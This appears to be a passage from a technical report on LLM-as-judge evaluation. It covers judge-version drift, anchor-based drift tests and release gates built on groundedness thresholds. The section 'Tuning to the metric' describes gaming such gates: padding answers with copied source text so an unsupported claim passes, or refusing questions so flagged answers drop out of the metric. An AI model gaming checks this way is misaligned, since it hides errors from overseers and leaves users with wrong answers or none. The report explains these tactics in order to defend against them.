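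Comparisons within one card are safer, because the developer runs the older model on the new test. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 and was significantly less likely to repeat errors that users had reported. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol on the same two measures. We can reasonably conclude that each model improved on the one before, but multiplying the improvements to compare Astra with GPT-5.5 wouldn't be safe, because the conversations and the grader may have changed between cards.

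Anthropic tests its models with false-premise questions, which assume something untrue. *Honesty & Hallucinations* explains that Anthropic made this test harder when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, so the results aren't comparable with those in earlier system cards. But Anthropic also ran older models on the harder version, so their scores can be compared with Mythos Preview's. Mythos Preview got 80.0%, Opus 4.6 got 76.0% and Haiku 4.5 got 56.7%.

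A small gap between scores may still not reflect a real difference between models. Fortune (2026) found that Astra's hallucination result changed between the first and final versions of the launch post. OpenAI told the magazine that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the run.

Testing on reported errors also gives newer models an advantage. Users of earlier models had complained about these conversations, so an earlier model had already failed in each one. If some complaints were about the older model in the comparison, a new model that was equally unreliable but made different mistakes would still look better. A fairer test would add conversations chosen without regard to which model had failed on them.

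## Are scores comparable when the judge model changes?

A company can also replace the judge without changing its assistant. It may want a cheaper or better judge, or the provider may retire the old version or update it without notice. To measure the effect, researchers have the old and new judges score the same fixed set of texts. Any difference in scores must then come from the judges, apart from the random variation that appears when one judge scores a text twice.

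### Three ways a judge can change

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, a paper from October 2026, write a judge's score as

s = g(w·z + b)

Here z lists the judge's assessments of a text on separate criteria, and w gives the weight of each criterion. The offset b shifts the total equally for every text. The function g converts the total into the final score, and a higher total always gives a higher score.

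If only b changes, the origin of the scale moves and the new judge is stricter or more lenient towards every text, as in the earlier example of two deployments with different intercepts. If the weights w change, the order of the texts can change. If g becomes almost flat, the judge gives nearly every text the same score.

Recalibration means finding a formula that converts old scores into new ones. It works for a moved origin because both judges compute the same w·z, and the old score reveals what that was:

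s_new = g_new(g_old⁻¹(s_old) − b_old + b_new)

On the right, only the old score varies between texts. The same approach works if the scale has stretched or shrunk a little, as long as the order hasn't changed.

It fails when the weights change. In this invented example, two judges assess answers on two criteria but weight them differently.

| Answer | Free of contradictions | Free of unmentioned claims | Old judge (weights 0.7 and 0.3) | New judge (weights 0.3 and 0.7) |
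|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The old judge gave both A and C 0.78, but the new judge gives them 0.62 and 0.82. No formula can turn 0.78 into both numbers, so the company would have to rescore the old answers with the new judge. Lost resolution is a worse problem. If a judge gives every answer a 7, any correction will also give them all the same number.

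### The version-shift experiment

Zhang and Yang tested three updates on 348 research proposals based on machine learning papers, which human reviewers had already rated. They used models that anyone can download, so no provider could alter a judge during the study, and they fixed most of their analysis plans in advance. The table covers 220 proposals for Qwen and Gemma and 300 for Mistral. Kendall's τ compares two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

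| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average score, in standard deviations | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| τ between the two versions | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| τ when the old version scores twice | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| τ when the new version scores twice | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Share of the top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |

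Qwen's version change comes closest to shifting every score by the same amount. Its two versions agreed with each other almost as well as each agreed with itself. When Zhang and Yang fitted a correction on 40 randomly chosen proposals, it typically removed about three quarters of the average gap. A correction fitted on 24 specially selected proposals made the gap slightly bigger, so the calibration sample needs to resemble the texts the judge will score.

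Gemma's average score changed little between versions, but the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest. Zhang and Yang treat this reversal as a sign that the new version ranks the proposals differently. However, a judge that only spread its scores further apart would produce the same pattern, and recalibration could fix that. The rankings are better evidence of a changed order, because the two versions agreed with each other much less than either agreed with itself. A straight-line correction fitted on all 220 proposals also removed less than 8% of the variation in the gap between the two versions' scores.

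The new Gemma was probably the better judge. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five models. An upgrade can therefore make a judge more accurate but its scores incomparable with the old ones.

The new version of Mistral differentiated less between proposals when scoring them. It gave 93% of them the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each. When asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones, unlike the old version. So it could still tell them apart, but the difference no longer affected its scores. On a set of 48 proposals, rewording the prompt reduced the share that received the most common score from 90% to between 50% and 73%.

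The 59% figure is less reliable. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about 70% of their top 30%, so 59% is not far from chance. But 38% of the old version's own selection changed when it scored the proposals a second time. The new selection also depends mostly on how the software breaks ties, because so many scores are tied. A later analysis in the same paper implies that only about 34% of the selection changed.

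The collapse didn't happen on every task. Zhang and Yang also had the judges review 48 pieces of code, half of them with a deliberate bug. The new Mistral gave its most common score to only 31% of these, and separated sound code from faulty code almost as well as the old version. An update could therefore ruin the scores in one deployment and leave them usable in another, even if both use the same judge.

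Changing the judge model shifted scores in both directions. GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on 220 proposals, but DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 0.42 more lenient than V4 Flash on a smaller set. With a pass mark of 6, the two GPT versions gave different pass/fail results for 33% of the proposals. Recalibration reduced this to 19%.

Zhang and Yang suggest that, before a new judge goes live, a company run about 200 judge calls on texts of known quality to check first for a collapse, then for a changed order, then for a moved origin. They count the order as changed if two versions agree less with each other than each does with itself. All four updates with the necessary data meet that condition, including Qwen and the GPT pair, which Zhang and Yang nevertheless treat as changes of origin. Real updates seem to mix these failures, so the size of the change in order matters as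 well as its presence.

### Version updates in essay grading

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested more model updates. Twelve models graded 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and most also graded 1,400 English essays. All five updates shifted the Brazilian scores by more than chance would explain.

| Update | Change in average score |
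|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Successive Sonnet updates moved the scores in opposite directions, so a company can't predict the next shift from the last one. If a school switched its judge from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its average would fall by 133 points even if its pupils wrote as well as before.

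Correlation with human grades would not reveal a constant shift like this. It ranged only from 0.47 to 0.56 across the twelve judges, while their average scores differed by up to 219 points. Sunkavalli had predicted that updates would change strictness but not a broader measure of agreement with humans, yet that measure clearly changed in four of the five cases. A change in agreement can therefore indicate that the judge has changed, but it doesn't show whether the new judge is stricter or more lenient.

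Calibration corrected the averages much better than the individual grades. With 100 human-graded essays for each version, the false 133-point decline shrank to about zero. But subtracting each judge's average error reduced the typical error on a single essay only from 191 points to 160. The remaining errors come partly from the human grades, which were taken from practice-essay websites that published little about their graders.

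In simulations, grading the same 20 essays with both versions of the judge model detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the other, the 19-point Opus shift, took about 100 essays.

This check requires access to both versions, or at least to saved scores from the old one. Partway through the study, the provider withdrew Sonnet 4 from accounts like Sunkavalli's, so that model never graded the English essays. A company that relies on a hosted judge should use it to score a fixed sample and save the results while the judge is still available.

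### When accuracy stays the same

Two equally accurate judges may not be interchangeable. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a July 2026 audit by Yang, Hou and Yang, compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax as judges on four datasets of human judgements. Three of the datasets involved choosing the better of two responses.

Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models, only two showed a clear gain in accuracy after correction for multiple tests. Both came from replacing the smallest Qwen3 model (1.7 billion parameters) with the next size up (4 billion). None of the MiniMax releases was clearly more accurate than the one before.

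The releases can still disagree on individual cases even though the audit found no gain in accuracy. The audit used McNemar's test, which compares the number of cases that only the old judge got right with the number that only the new judge got right. Suppose a new judge fixes 100 of the old one's errors and makes 100 new ones. Its accuracy is unchanged and the test finds no difference, but 200 verdicts have changed. If the new errors are concentrated in one product, that product's score will change while overall accuracy stays the same.

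Asking the same judge several times doesn't help much. Yang and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time on one dataset with a single vote and 48.2% with a majority vote of five, because it tended to repeat its mistakes. Better models were still somewhat biased by the order of the responses, and the newest MiniMax model changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two responses were swapped.

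### Seven models and the same earnings calls

Switching to a judge from another company can change scores even more. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different developers score 1,946 earnings calls, in which managers answer questions from financial analysts. The models all had the same instructions for 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk.

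The rank correlation between two models averaged 0.52, but it was 0.85 for sentiment and only 0.32 for integrity. On average, about 34% of the variation in scores came from differences between calls that the models agreed on. Another 33% came from some models scoring consistently higher than others. Calibration could remove that variation, but not the remaining 32%, which came from how particular models scored particular calls.

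More precise instructions didn't solve the problem. For one measure, the judge models were asked for the number of specific details, such as names, dates and sums of money, divided by the number of words. This measure had the lowest correlation of all, at 0.23. The median count of details ranged from 12 for OpenAI's model to 100 for Google's, and some models reported only about a tenth of the true number of words. Using the true word count raised the correlation to 0.47.

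Claim-by-claim grounding metrics are also ratios. Software can do their arithmetic, but two judges could still split the same answer differently.

Some models also barely distinguished between calls. Anthropic's and Alibaba's gave a political-risk score of exactly zero to more than 99% of the calls, while the other five found some risk in 12% to 42%. In one call, Best Buy's managers discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's and Alibaba's models both picked out that passage but applied different definitions of political risk. OpenAI's scored the risk at 0.75, and Alibaba's scored it at 0 even though its explanation mentioned the tariffs.

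Averaging the scores from all seven models produced reliable rankings for 10 of the 13 measures but reliable score levels for only 5. Boustanifar and Mansouri mostly used cheaper models from late 2025. They found that newer frontier models disagreed less, though a substantial gap remained.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed product

In a live product, both the assistant's answers and the judge can change. If the average score falls, a team needs to know whether to fix the assistant or recalibrate the judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to find out.

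The team starts with an anchor set, a fixed set of answers and their human labels. The current judge scores a randomly chosen answer from this set at regular intervals, for example after every five live answers. Changes to the assistant can't affect the answers in the anchor set, so a lasting change in their scores must come from the judge.

For each anchor, the software computes the gap between the judge's score y and the human label h, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and rescales it:

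G = (y − h + 1) / 2

A value of 0.5 means the judge and the human agree. Before monitoring begins, the team calculates the original judge's average gap, G₀. The judge doesn't have to match the human labels, because the test only measures changes from G₀.

The test works like a series of bets that the judge has become stricter. It starts with one unit of money and multiplies it after each anchor by

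e = 1 + λ(G₀ − G)

where λ is the size of the bet, which can depend only on earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, e averages 1 and the money shouldn't grow. A mathematical result called Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of it ever reaching 100 units is at most 1 in 100, however long the test runs. A second bet, with the sign reversed, looks for a more lenient judge. With five rating scales there are ten bets, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.

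Suppose G₀ is 0.5, λ is 1 and the judge becomes 0.2 stricter on every anchor. G then falls to 0.4. Each anchor multiplies the money by 1.1, so it passes 100 after 49 anchors, or about 245 live answers at one anchor per five live answers. Real gaps are noisier, and small changes take longer to detect.

A separate sequential test looks for falls in the live scores. The software then combines the two tests:

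- If neither test raises an alarm, it reports no change.
- If the anchor alarm comes first, or within a set number of answers after the live alarm, it blames the judge.
- If only the live test raises an alarm, or the anchor alarm comes too late, it blames the system.

The waiting period is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the live scores, and the live test may notice first.

Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 items, using 200 anchors and a waiting period of 300 items. One dataset contained general assistant responses and the other summaries. One change to the judge was a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient on most scales. The other was a new prompt that demanded stricter scoring.

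| | Assistant responses | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Change of model detected | 60 of 60 streams | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt correctly blamed on the judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| False alarms from the anchor test | 3% of unchanged streams | 3% |
| False alarms from a rolling test | 75% of unchanged streams | 67% |

Li describes the rolling test as the usual industry practice. It checks the latest scores for a significant change at the 5% level whenever a new score arrives. Twenty independent checks at that level would give at least one false alarm 64% of the time, and a stream of 1,200 items with an anchor after every five allows up to 240 checks.

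The live test flags only falling scores, so switching to a more lenient judge model was unlikely to cause a false alarm about the system. The stricter prompt is better evidence than the model change because it lowered the live scores.

The method also needs enough anchors. With 50 anchors and one check every 20 items, it detected the change of model in only 4 of 60 streams on each dataset. When Li made the judge artificially stricter, that set-up, with a shorter waiting period of 50 items, wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 streams of assistant responses and 58 of 60 streams of summaries.

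Li assumes that the human labels stay valid. If a company changes its definition of a hallucination, it has to relabel the anchors. The test also pools all topics, so it could miss a judge that changed only on, say, legal questions. If the judge and the assistant both get worse, the software reports only the change in the judge, and the team has to check the assistant again after recalibrating.

The average gap could also stay almost unchanged when a judge becomes stricter on weak answers and more lenient on strong ones, as Gemma did. The anchor test would then probably miss the shift, even though the order of the answers had changed. Comparing the old and new rankings of the anchors would help to catch it.

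### Evidence from groundedness judges

Most of this evidence comes from research proposals, essays, general quality ratings and company text. The closest case to groundedness is Li's summaries, particularly their accuracy ratings. The change of model raised these ratings by 0.031, and the stricter prompt lowered them by 0.097. In both cases, accuracy shifted the least of the four rating scales. This would make sense if checking facts depends less on a judge's taste than rating overall quality does. Still, the 0.031 shift is nearly half the gap between the housing assistant's score of 0.75 and the legal tool's 0.82.

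The best direct evidence comes from Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark, which tests whether long answers stick to a supplied document. The benchmark's second version, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), kept the same tasks but replaced all the judges and revised their prompt. The paper compares judges on 320 human-labelled answers, 68 of them ungrounded. The counts in the table follow from the published precision and recall.

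| Judge | Prompt | Ungrounded answers caught (of 68) | Grounded answers wrongly flagged (of 252) | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Old | 10 | 3 | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Old | 23 | 19 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | Old | 20 | 29 | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Old | 19 | 54 | 23% |
| GPT-5 | Old | 19 | 18 | 12% |
| GPT-5 | New | 46 | 69 | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | New | 33 | 42 | 23% |

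The two Gemini Pro models judged the same answers with the same prompt, so comparing them isolates the effect of changing the model. The newer model flagged 13% of the answers, compared with 4% for the older one. It caught more than twice as many ungrounded answers but also wrongly flagged more grounded ones, as expected from a stricter judge.

Changing the prompt had an even larger effect. GPT-5 flagged 12% of the answers with the old prompt and 36% with the new one. Its sensitivity rose from 28% to 68%, and its specificity fell from 93% to 73%. At these error rates, if the true share of ungrounded answers fell by ten points, the share GPT-5 flagged would fall by about two points with the old prompt and four with the new one.

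The benchmark averages its judges' scores. On these 320 answers, the three original judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) would rate an average of 14% ungrounded, and the two new ones (GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) would rate 30% ungrounded. The human figure is 21%. A model that gave the same answers would seem to give about twice as many ungrounded ones under the new judges, so scores from the two versions of the benchmark aren't comparable.

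More recent judges also disagree about individual answers. *Universal Pathologies, Conditional Consequences* (Akarsu and Özdemir, 2026) used both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 to judge whether 300 answers about aerospace requirements were faithful to the retrieved text. The two models' agreement was 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without human labels, we can't tell which judge was right.

Akarsu and Özdemir also report that GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 41% of the items when they used a different embedding model for the search. They treat this as a sign that the judge is fragile, but many of the new verdicts may have been correct. The new search changed the context, and because they ran the whole system again, the answers could have changed too.

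*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found similar agreement (0.35) between Ragas scores based on GPT-5.1 and direct ratings by Claude Opus 4.7 on 220 samples. The two sets of scores differed in method as well as judge, so this figure probably understates how well the two models would agree using the same method.

Changing the judge model often affects the size of a score difference more than its direction. In *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026), three judges scored the same outputs before and after a process meant to reduce hallucinations. On one indicator, all three judges' scores moved in the same direction, but the size of the change ranged from 0.006 to 0.181. A company could reasonably conclude from such results that the process had some effect, but not how large it was.

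When two systems score close together, changing the judge can even change which one ranks higher. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) compared two systems and found the same overall winner with a GPT-4 judge and a Llama 3.3 judge, but on short queries the difference was significant only with the Llama judge. In Mohammadi's pilot, one model's lead disappeared when a stronger judge scored the same answers. Tamber and colleagues found that the order of the top two models depended on the judge, although the judge that reversed the order counted 29 hallucinated responses for one and 31 for the other.

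Cut-offs are especially unlikely to carry over from one judge to another. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) sets separate boundaries between no, weak and strong hallucination for each of its four judges, because the same score from two judges can indicate different severity. A company that changes its judge should therefore expect to reset its cut-off, using human labels for answers from its own product.

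## What goes wrong when one threshold gates every release?

A release gate blocks a release unless a score passes a set threshold. The threshold matters most when software enforces it, because the software can block a release before anyone has read the answers. A company that uses the same gate for every product assumes that a given score means the same thing in all of them.

### How a gate works

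Microsoft's *Quality Gates for Copilot Studio* describes a gate for assistants built with Copilot Studio, the company's tool for building chatbots. Each time a developer submits or revises a change, the software rebuilds the assistant from the changed files, loads it into a test environment and runs a fixed set of test questions. Graders pass or fail each answer. If the share of passes is below the team's threshold, the developer can't merge the change into the product.

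That gate has two cut-offs, one for each answer's score and one for the share of answers that must pass. Other gates average the scores. In Microsoft's training unit *Integrate evaluations into GitHub Actions*, the software posts a mean groundedness score for reviewers, such as 4.25 out of 5 over 150 test answers. The example results file also records how many answers failed, but the posted comment leaves it out. Microsoft advises that a person still make the final decision.

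A gate on the pass rate and a gate on the mean score can accept different versions of an assistant. Suppose one version scores 3 out of 5 on every answer, while another scores 5 on 90% of answers and 2 on the rest. If 3 is the lowest passing score, the first version passes on every answer with a mean of 3, and the second passes on 90% with a mean of 4.7. A gate that requires 95% of answers to pass would accept only the first version, and a gate that requires a mean of 4 would accept only the second.

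### Default thresholds

The large cloud providers all sell groundedness checks, each with its own scale. The table draws on Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators*, Amazon Web Services' *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* and Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*. It also includes Rasa, a tool for building chat assistants, based on Rivera's *Evidence and relevance checks for Rasa agent replies*.

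| Check | Result for each answer | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Groundedness | 1 to 5 | 3 by default |
| Microsoft Groundedness Pro | True or false | None to set |
| Amazon contextual grounding | Score that the customer compares with a threshold from 0 to 0.99 | Customer's choice, with 0.7 suggested for some uses |
| Google check grounding | 0 to 1 | None for the overall score |
| Rasa groundedness | Share of statements supported | 0.5 if the user sets nothing |

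Only some of these are release thresholds. Amazon's check runs on live traffic and blocks individual answers. Google's default of 0.6 sets how strong the evidence must be before the software attaches a citation to a claim, so anyone who used it as a release threshold would be using it for a purpose Google didn't intend.

Microsoft's ordinary evaluator uses whichever judge model the customer picks, so two teams that both use the default threshold of 3 may be applying different standards. Google's check treats each sentence as one claim. In an example from its documentation, an answer correctly names James Cameron as the director of *Titanic*, then lists Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet as its stars. Because Pitt is wrong, the second sentence gets no credit for Winslet, and the answer scores 0.54. If the answer had named the two actors in separate sentences, two of its three claims would have been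 correct.

Rivera warns that thresholds aren't portable, for a reason that applies to any score based on the share of supported statements. An answer with two statements can only score 0, 0.5 or 1, so a threshold of 0.8 requires both to be supported. The effect is stranger for longer answers. The table's figures hold if each statement has an independent 5% chance of being unsupported and the judge makes no mistakes.

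| Statements in the answer | Unsupported statements allowed at 0.8 | Answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 90% |
| 4 | 0 | 81% |
| 5 | 1 | 98% |
| 9 | 1 | 93% |
| 10 | 2 | 99% |

Two products with the same error rate per statement would get different results from a gate requiring 90% of answers to pass. The product that usually gives four statements per answer would fail, while the one that usually gives five would pass easily.

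### What companies have published

*A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) gives the fullest public account of release gates, describing those for Dash, Dropbox's workplace search assistant. Dropbox tests every proposed change on about 150 standard questions. A change is blocked if citations are missing or if it misses a numerical limit, such as a minimum of 0.85 on a measure of whether the search found the right documents. Scores for tone and formatting go to a dashboard and don't block a change. Later gates use larger test sets and stricter thresholds, and engineers read 5% to 10% of the main test suite by hand before each release.

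Xu, Flores and Jain (2026) write in *Building Ask DoorDash (Part 3)* that DoorDash, a delivery company, set a "production launch bar" for its ordering assistant, but they don't give its value. They report that scores dropped sharply when the company replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, because the new model formatted some search requests differently and interpreted parts of the prompt differently from the model the prompt had been tuned for. After small fixes, quality matched the old model's and the assistant's response time fell by 35%. It would have been right to block the first version, which was worse, but its low score was a poor guide to which model was better.

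Xu and colleagues also found that "a real share" of the failures their system flagged were faults in the testing software or the judge.

Public evidence on this question is thin. The Dropbox limit applies to document search, and the DoorDash bar covers the quality of whole conversations, so neither is a groundedness threshold. Neither account reports how often a gate blocked a sound release or let a bad one through. The clearest recommendation of a single groundedness figure comes from Openlayer, an evaluation software vendor, which advises blocking any release with groundedness below 85%. Its documentation page *Hallucination* has an example test that requires a hallucination score below 0.1 and describes that score as essentially the complement of faithfulness. An assistant that was 88% faithful would fail the second test, but would pass the first if groundedness and faithfulness agreed.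 The failures that follow are therefore mostly worked examples of what a common threshold can do, and nobody has published how often they happen.

### A 6% limit for three deployments

The invented deployments A, B and C from earlier show the basic problem. Suppose the company blocks any release where the metric flags more than 6% of answers.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share of hallucinated answers | 5% | 5% | 10% |
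| Flagged rate | 5.9% | 13.5% | 4.9% |
| Result | Passes | Blocked | Passes |
| Highest true share that would pass | 5.1% | None | 12.8% |

The gate blocks B and passes C, which has twice as many hallucinated answers. The last row comes from setting the flagged rate to 0.06 and solving for prevalence:

π = (0.06 − (1 − Sp)) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For B the result is negative. The metric wrongly flags 10% of B's grounded answers, so B would fail even if it never hallucinated. Its developers could spend months improving the assistant and still not pass the gate. C's developers could let the true share rise to almost 13% before the gate blocked a release.

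Moving the limit doesn't help. C has the lowest flagged rate of the three, so any limit strict enough to block C also blocks the other two. A limit loose enough to pass B, at 13.5%, would let C go up to 32%.

### A company-wide average

Some companies may prefer to check one average across all their products. Suppose the smallest of three products gets much worse.

| Product | Answers per month | Flagged before | Flagged after |
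|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 80,000 | 4% | 4% |
| Billing | 15,000 | 5% | 5% |
| Health insurance | 5,000 | 5% | 20% |
| All products | 100,000 | 4.2% | 4.95% |

The flagged rate for health insurance quadruples, but the company still passes with an average of 6%. The average wouldn't reach the limit until 41% of the insurance answers were flagged. Giving each product equal weight would raise the average to 9.7%, which is over the limit, but a small product's random variation would then count as much as a large one's.

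The average flagged rate can also rise when hallucinations become less common. If C handles 90% of a company's traffic and B handles 10%, the overall flagged rate is 5.8%, which passes. If the company moves customers until B handles 20%, the rate rises to 6.6% and the gate blocks the next release. Yet the true share of hallucinated answers has fallen from 9.5% to 9%, because B hallucinates less often than C.

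The tools make averaging easy. In Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience V1BETA API*, the hallucination result is a single average from 0 to 1. Openlayer's example test has a setting that restricts the test to part of the data, but the setting is left empty. A team that uses such a setting to test each product, language and type of question separately will see regressions that the average hides, but each score will be noisier because it covers fewer answers.

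### A change of judge

If all the products share a judge, updating the judge changes all their scores on the same day. Suppose the new version wrongly flags two more grounded answers in every hundred. A's flagged rate rises from 5.9% to 7.8%, and C's from 4.9% to 6.7%. Both are now blocked, along with B, although none of the assistants has changed.

People would notice that, because every team's release would fail on the same morning and someone would probably check the judge. A more lenient judge is more dangerous because it causes no failures that would prompt a check. The true share of hallucinated answers in A could double while the dashboard still showed 5.9%.

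The change can be accidental. Amazon's grounding check has two versions, Classic and Standard, and AWS warns that the same answer can score differently in each. Classic marks an answer down for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing, while Standard allows for both. If an engineer updates the settings through the API without naming a version, the check goes back to Classic. Someone who only meant to edit an error message could therefore make the check stricter for every product that shares those settings, even though the threshold is still 0.7. AWS advises customers to test their thresholds on their own data before switching versions.

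### Errors that cost different amounts

Even a perfect metric wouldn't justify the same threshold for every product. Suppose a wrong answer costs a recipe assistant's users £2 on average and a pension assistant's users £200. If 5% of each product's answers were actually wrong, 10,000 answers would cost users £1,000 in the first product and £100,000 in the second.

The same goes for filters that block single answers. If q is the probability that an answer is hallucinated, M is the cost of letting a hallucination through and B is the cost of blocking a sound answer, blocking is worthwhile when

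q > B / (M + B)

With M at £200 and B at £2, the pension assistant should block any answer with more than about a 1% chance of being wrong. If blocking a good recipe costs £1, the recipe assistant should block only when that chance is above 33%. A team would need labelled answers from its own product to find which grounding score corresponds to a 1% chance of error, because the score isn't a probability.

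AWS's *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications* similarly suggests that a financial application may need a high threshold, which will block more answers. Microsoft also varies its internal requirements by risk. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* says that nearly 2,500 generative AI cases went through review in the year to June 2026. Staff answer a few factual questions about a product, and the system assigns requirements based on their answers. The process covers many risks besides hallucination, but it is an example of a company using one procedure for every product while varying the requirements.

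### Repeated attempts

A gate tests a sample, so luck affects the result. Suppose a system has a long-run flagged rate of 7% and the limit is 6%. It should fail. With 300 fresh answers it passes if the metric flags 18 or fewer, and the chance of that is

P(X ≤ 18) ≈ 0.29

where X, the number of flags, follows a binomial distribution with 300 trials and a probability of 0.07. A developer who tries again after each failure has more chances. The probability of at least one pass in three independent attempts is

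1 − (1 − 0.29)³ ≈ 0.64

So a system that should fail will probably pass by the third attempt, even if the developer changes nothing that matters. The next table gives the same calculation for other sample sizes.

| Answers tested | Passes on one attempt | Passes at least once in three |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 39% | 77% |
| 300 | 29% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 31% |
| 3,000 | 2% | 5% |

Published test sets are at the small end of this range. Dropbox runs about 150 questions on each change, DoorDash's full test has 400 simulated conversations, and a training exercise in Microsoft's *Automated evaluation with cloud evaluators* has 89 answers.

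Good systems can also fail by chance. System A's long-run rate of 5.9% is within the limit, but it would fail about 41% of tests that use 300 answers. Developers know that many failures are just noise, so retries look reasonable to them.

The calculation assumes a new sample of questions for each attempt. Many teams reuse the same questions, which makes successive results more alike and a lucky pass less likely. But a developer who edits the prompt after every failure will gradually fit it to those questions, so the test score rises faster than the quality of answers to real users.

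Counting every attempt reduces the role of luck. If the company pooled all three samples and applied the 6% limit to the 900 answers, the system with a 7% rate would pass about 13% of the time instead of 64%. Pooling only makes sense if the system hasn't materially changed between attempts. After a real fix, the team needs a new and preferably larger sample, because the old answers came from an earlier version of the system.

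### Tuning to the metric

Developers who have to pass a gate will look for whatever raises the score. Microsoft (2025) recommends optimising a retrieval assistant against its groundedness and relevance evaluators before release. This is often sensible, but some ways of raising a groundedness score don't help users.

An assistant can pass the threshold without fixing an unsupported claim by copying text from the source. Suppose an answer makes three claims and one is unsupported, for a score of 0.67. If the assistant adds two sentences taken word for word from the source, four of the five claims are supported, and the answer passes at 0.8 with the unsupported claim still in it. A relevance check might not catch the padding, because Amazon's check counts a whole answer as relevant if any chunk of it is. Godbole and Jia found that older evaluators tended to accept unsupported claims that reused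 the source's wording, so copying may also hide the unsupported claim itself.

A system can also pass by refusing more often if the metric excludes refusals, as Vectara's leaderboard does. A system with 21 flagged answers out of 300 fails at 7%. If it declined ten of those questions, five of which had led to flagged answers, it would pass with 16 flagged answers out of 290, or 5.5%. Five users who would have received a sound answer would get none.

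A second measure can make both tactics less rewarding. Microsoft offers a completeness score alongside groundedness, but the completeness score needs a reference answer for each question. Rivera tests refusals by asking about a policy that isn't in the source and using a description of the proper refusal as the reference text. An assistant that invents a policy then scores badly. A team would also need questions that the source answers, so that an assistant couldn't pass by refusing everything.

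Some evidence on optimising against this kind of score is more encouraging than these examples. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a model that searches for information and reasons about it before answering. Earlier systems of this type learned only from whether the final answer was correct. Zhou and colleagues added rewards for faithfulness, such as whether the model's reasoning properly used the text it had just retrieved. That measure improved by around 14% over a comparable system, and a measure of whether the answer followed from the reasoning improved by around 7.7%. These gains didn't reduce accuracy, which the paper describes as better than the older system's in one place and comparable in another.

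The results for the older systems show that a gate that checks only one thing can miss a large difference between systems. Two versions of Search-R1 answered 48% and 49% of one set of questions correctly, so an accuracy gate would treat them as equals. But when a judge model scored how well their reasoning used the retrieved text, one got 0.685 and the other 0.241.

*How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses* (Jumani and Meyerzon, 2026) describes an example from Dropbox that is closer to a product team's work. The team first adjusted its judges to agree with a small set of human ratings. It then had software propose changes to the assistant's prompt, replay past conversations and keep the changes that the judges scored well. After launch, incomplete answers fell by 26% and answers became about 10% shorter, whereas padding would have made them longer.

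Both projects used more than one measure, which probably made it harder to raise scores by copying or refusing, but neither establishes whether people would find the answers better grounded. Zhou and colleagues measured faithfulness with automatic methods, mainly a judge model. Jumani and Meyerzon describe human ratings of the original conversations but no separate human rating of the new ones. If the judges consistently missed some kinds of error, the optimised prompt could exploit this and the reported gains would look the same.

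### The case for a single gate

A common rule still has advantages. Before Dropbox introduced shared tests, product managers and engineers each judged answers by their own standard, and faults reached users because no check caught them. Kulkarni and colleagues at Dropbox report that common dashboards replaced these debates with numbers. They were surprised by how many regressions came from small prompt edits. Changing one word could badly damage citation accuracy. Few people would ask for a careful review of such a small change, so it is useful to have a gate that tests every change. However, the team also needed specialised judges for some languages and technical subjects.

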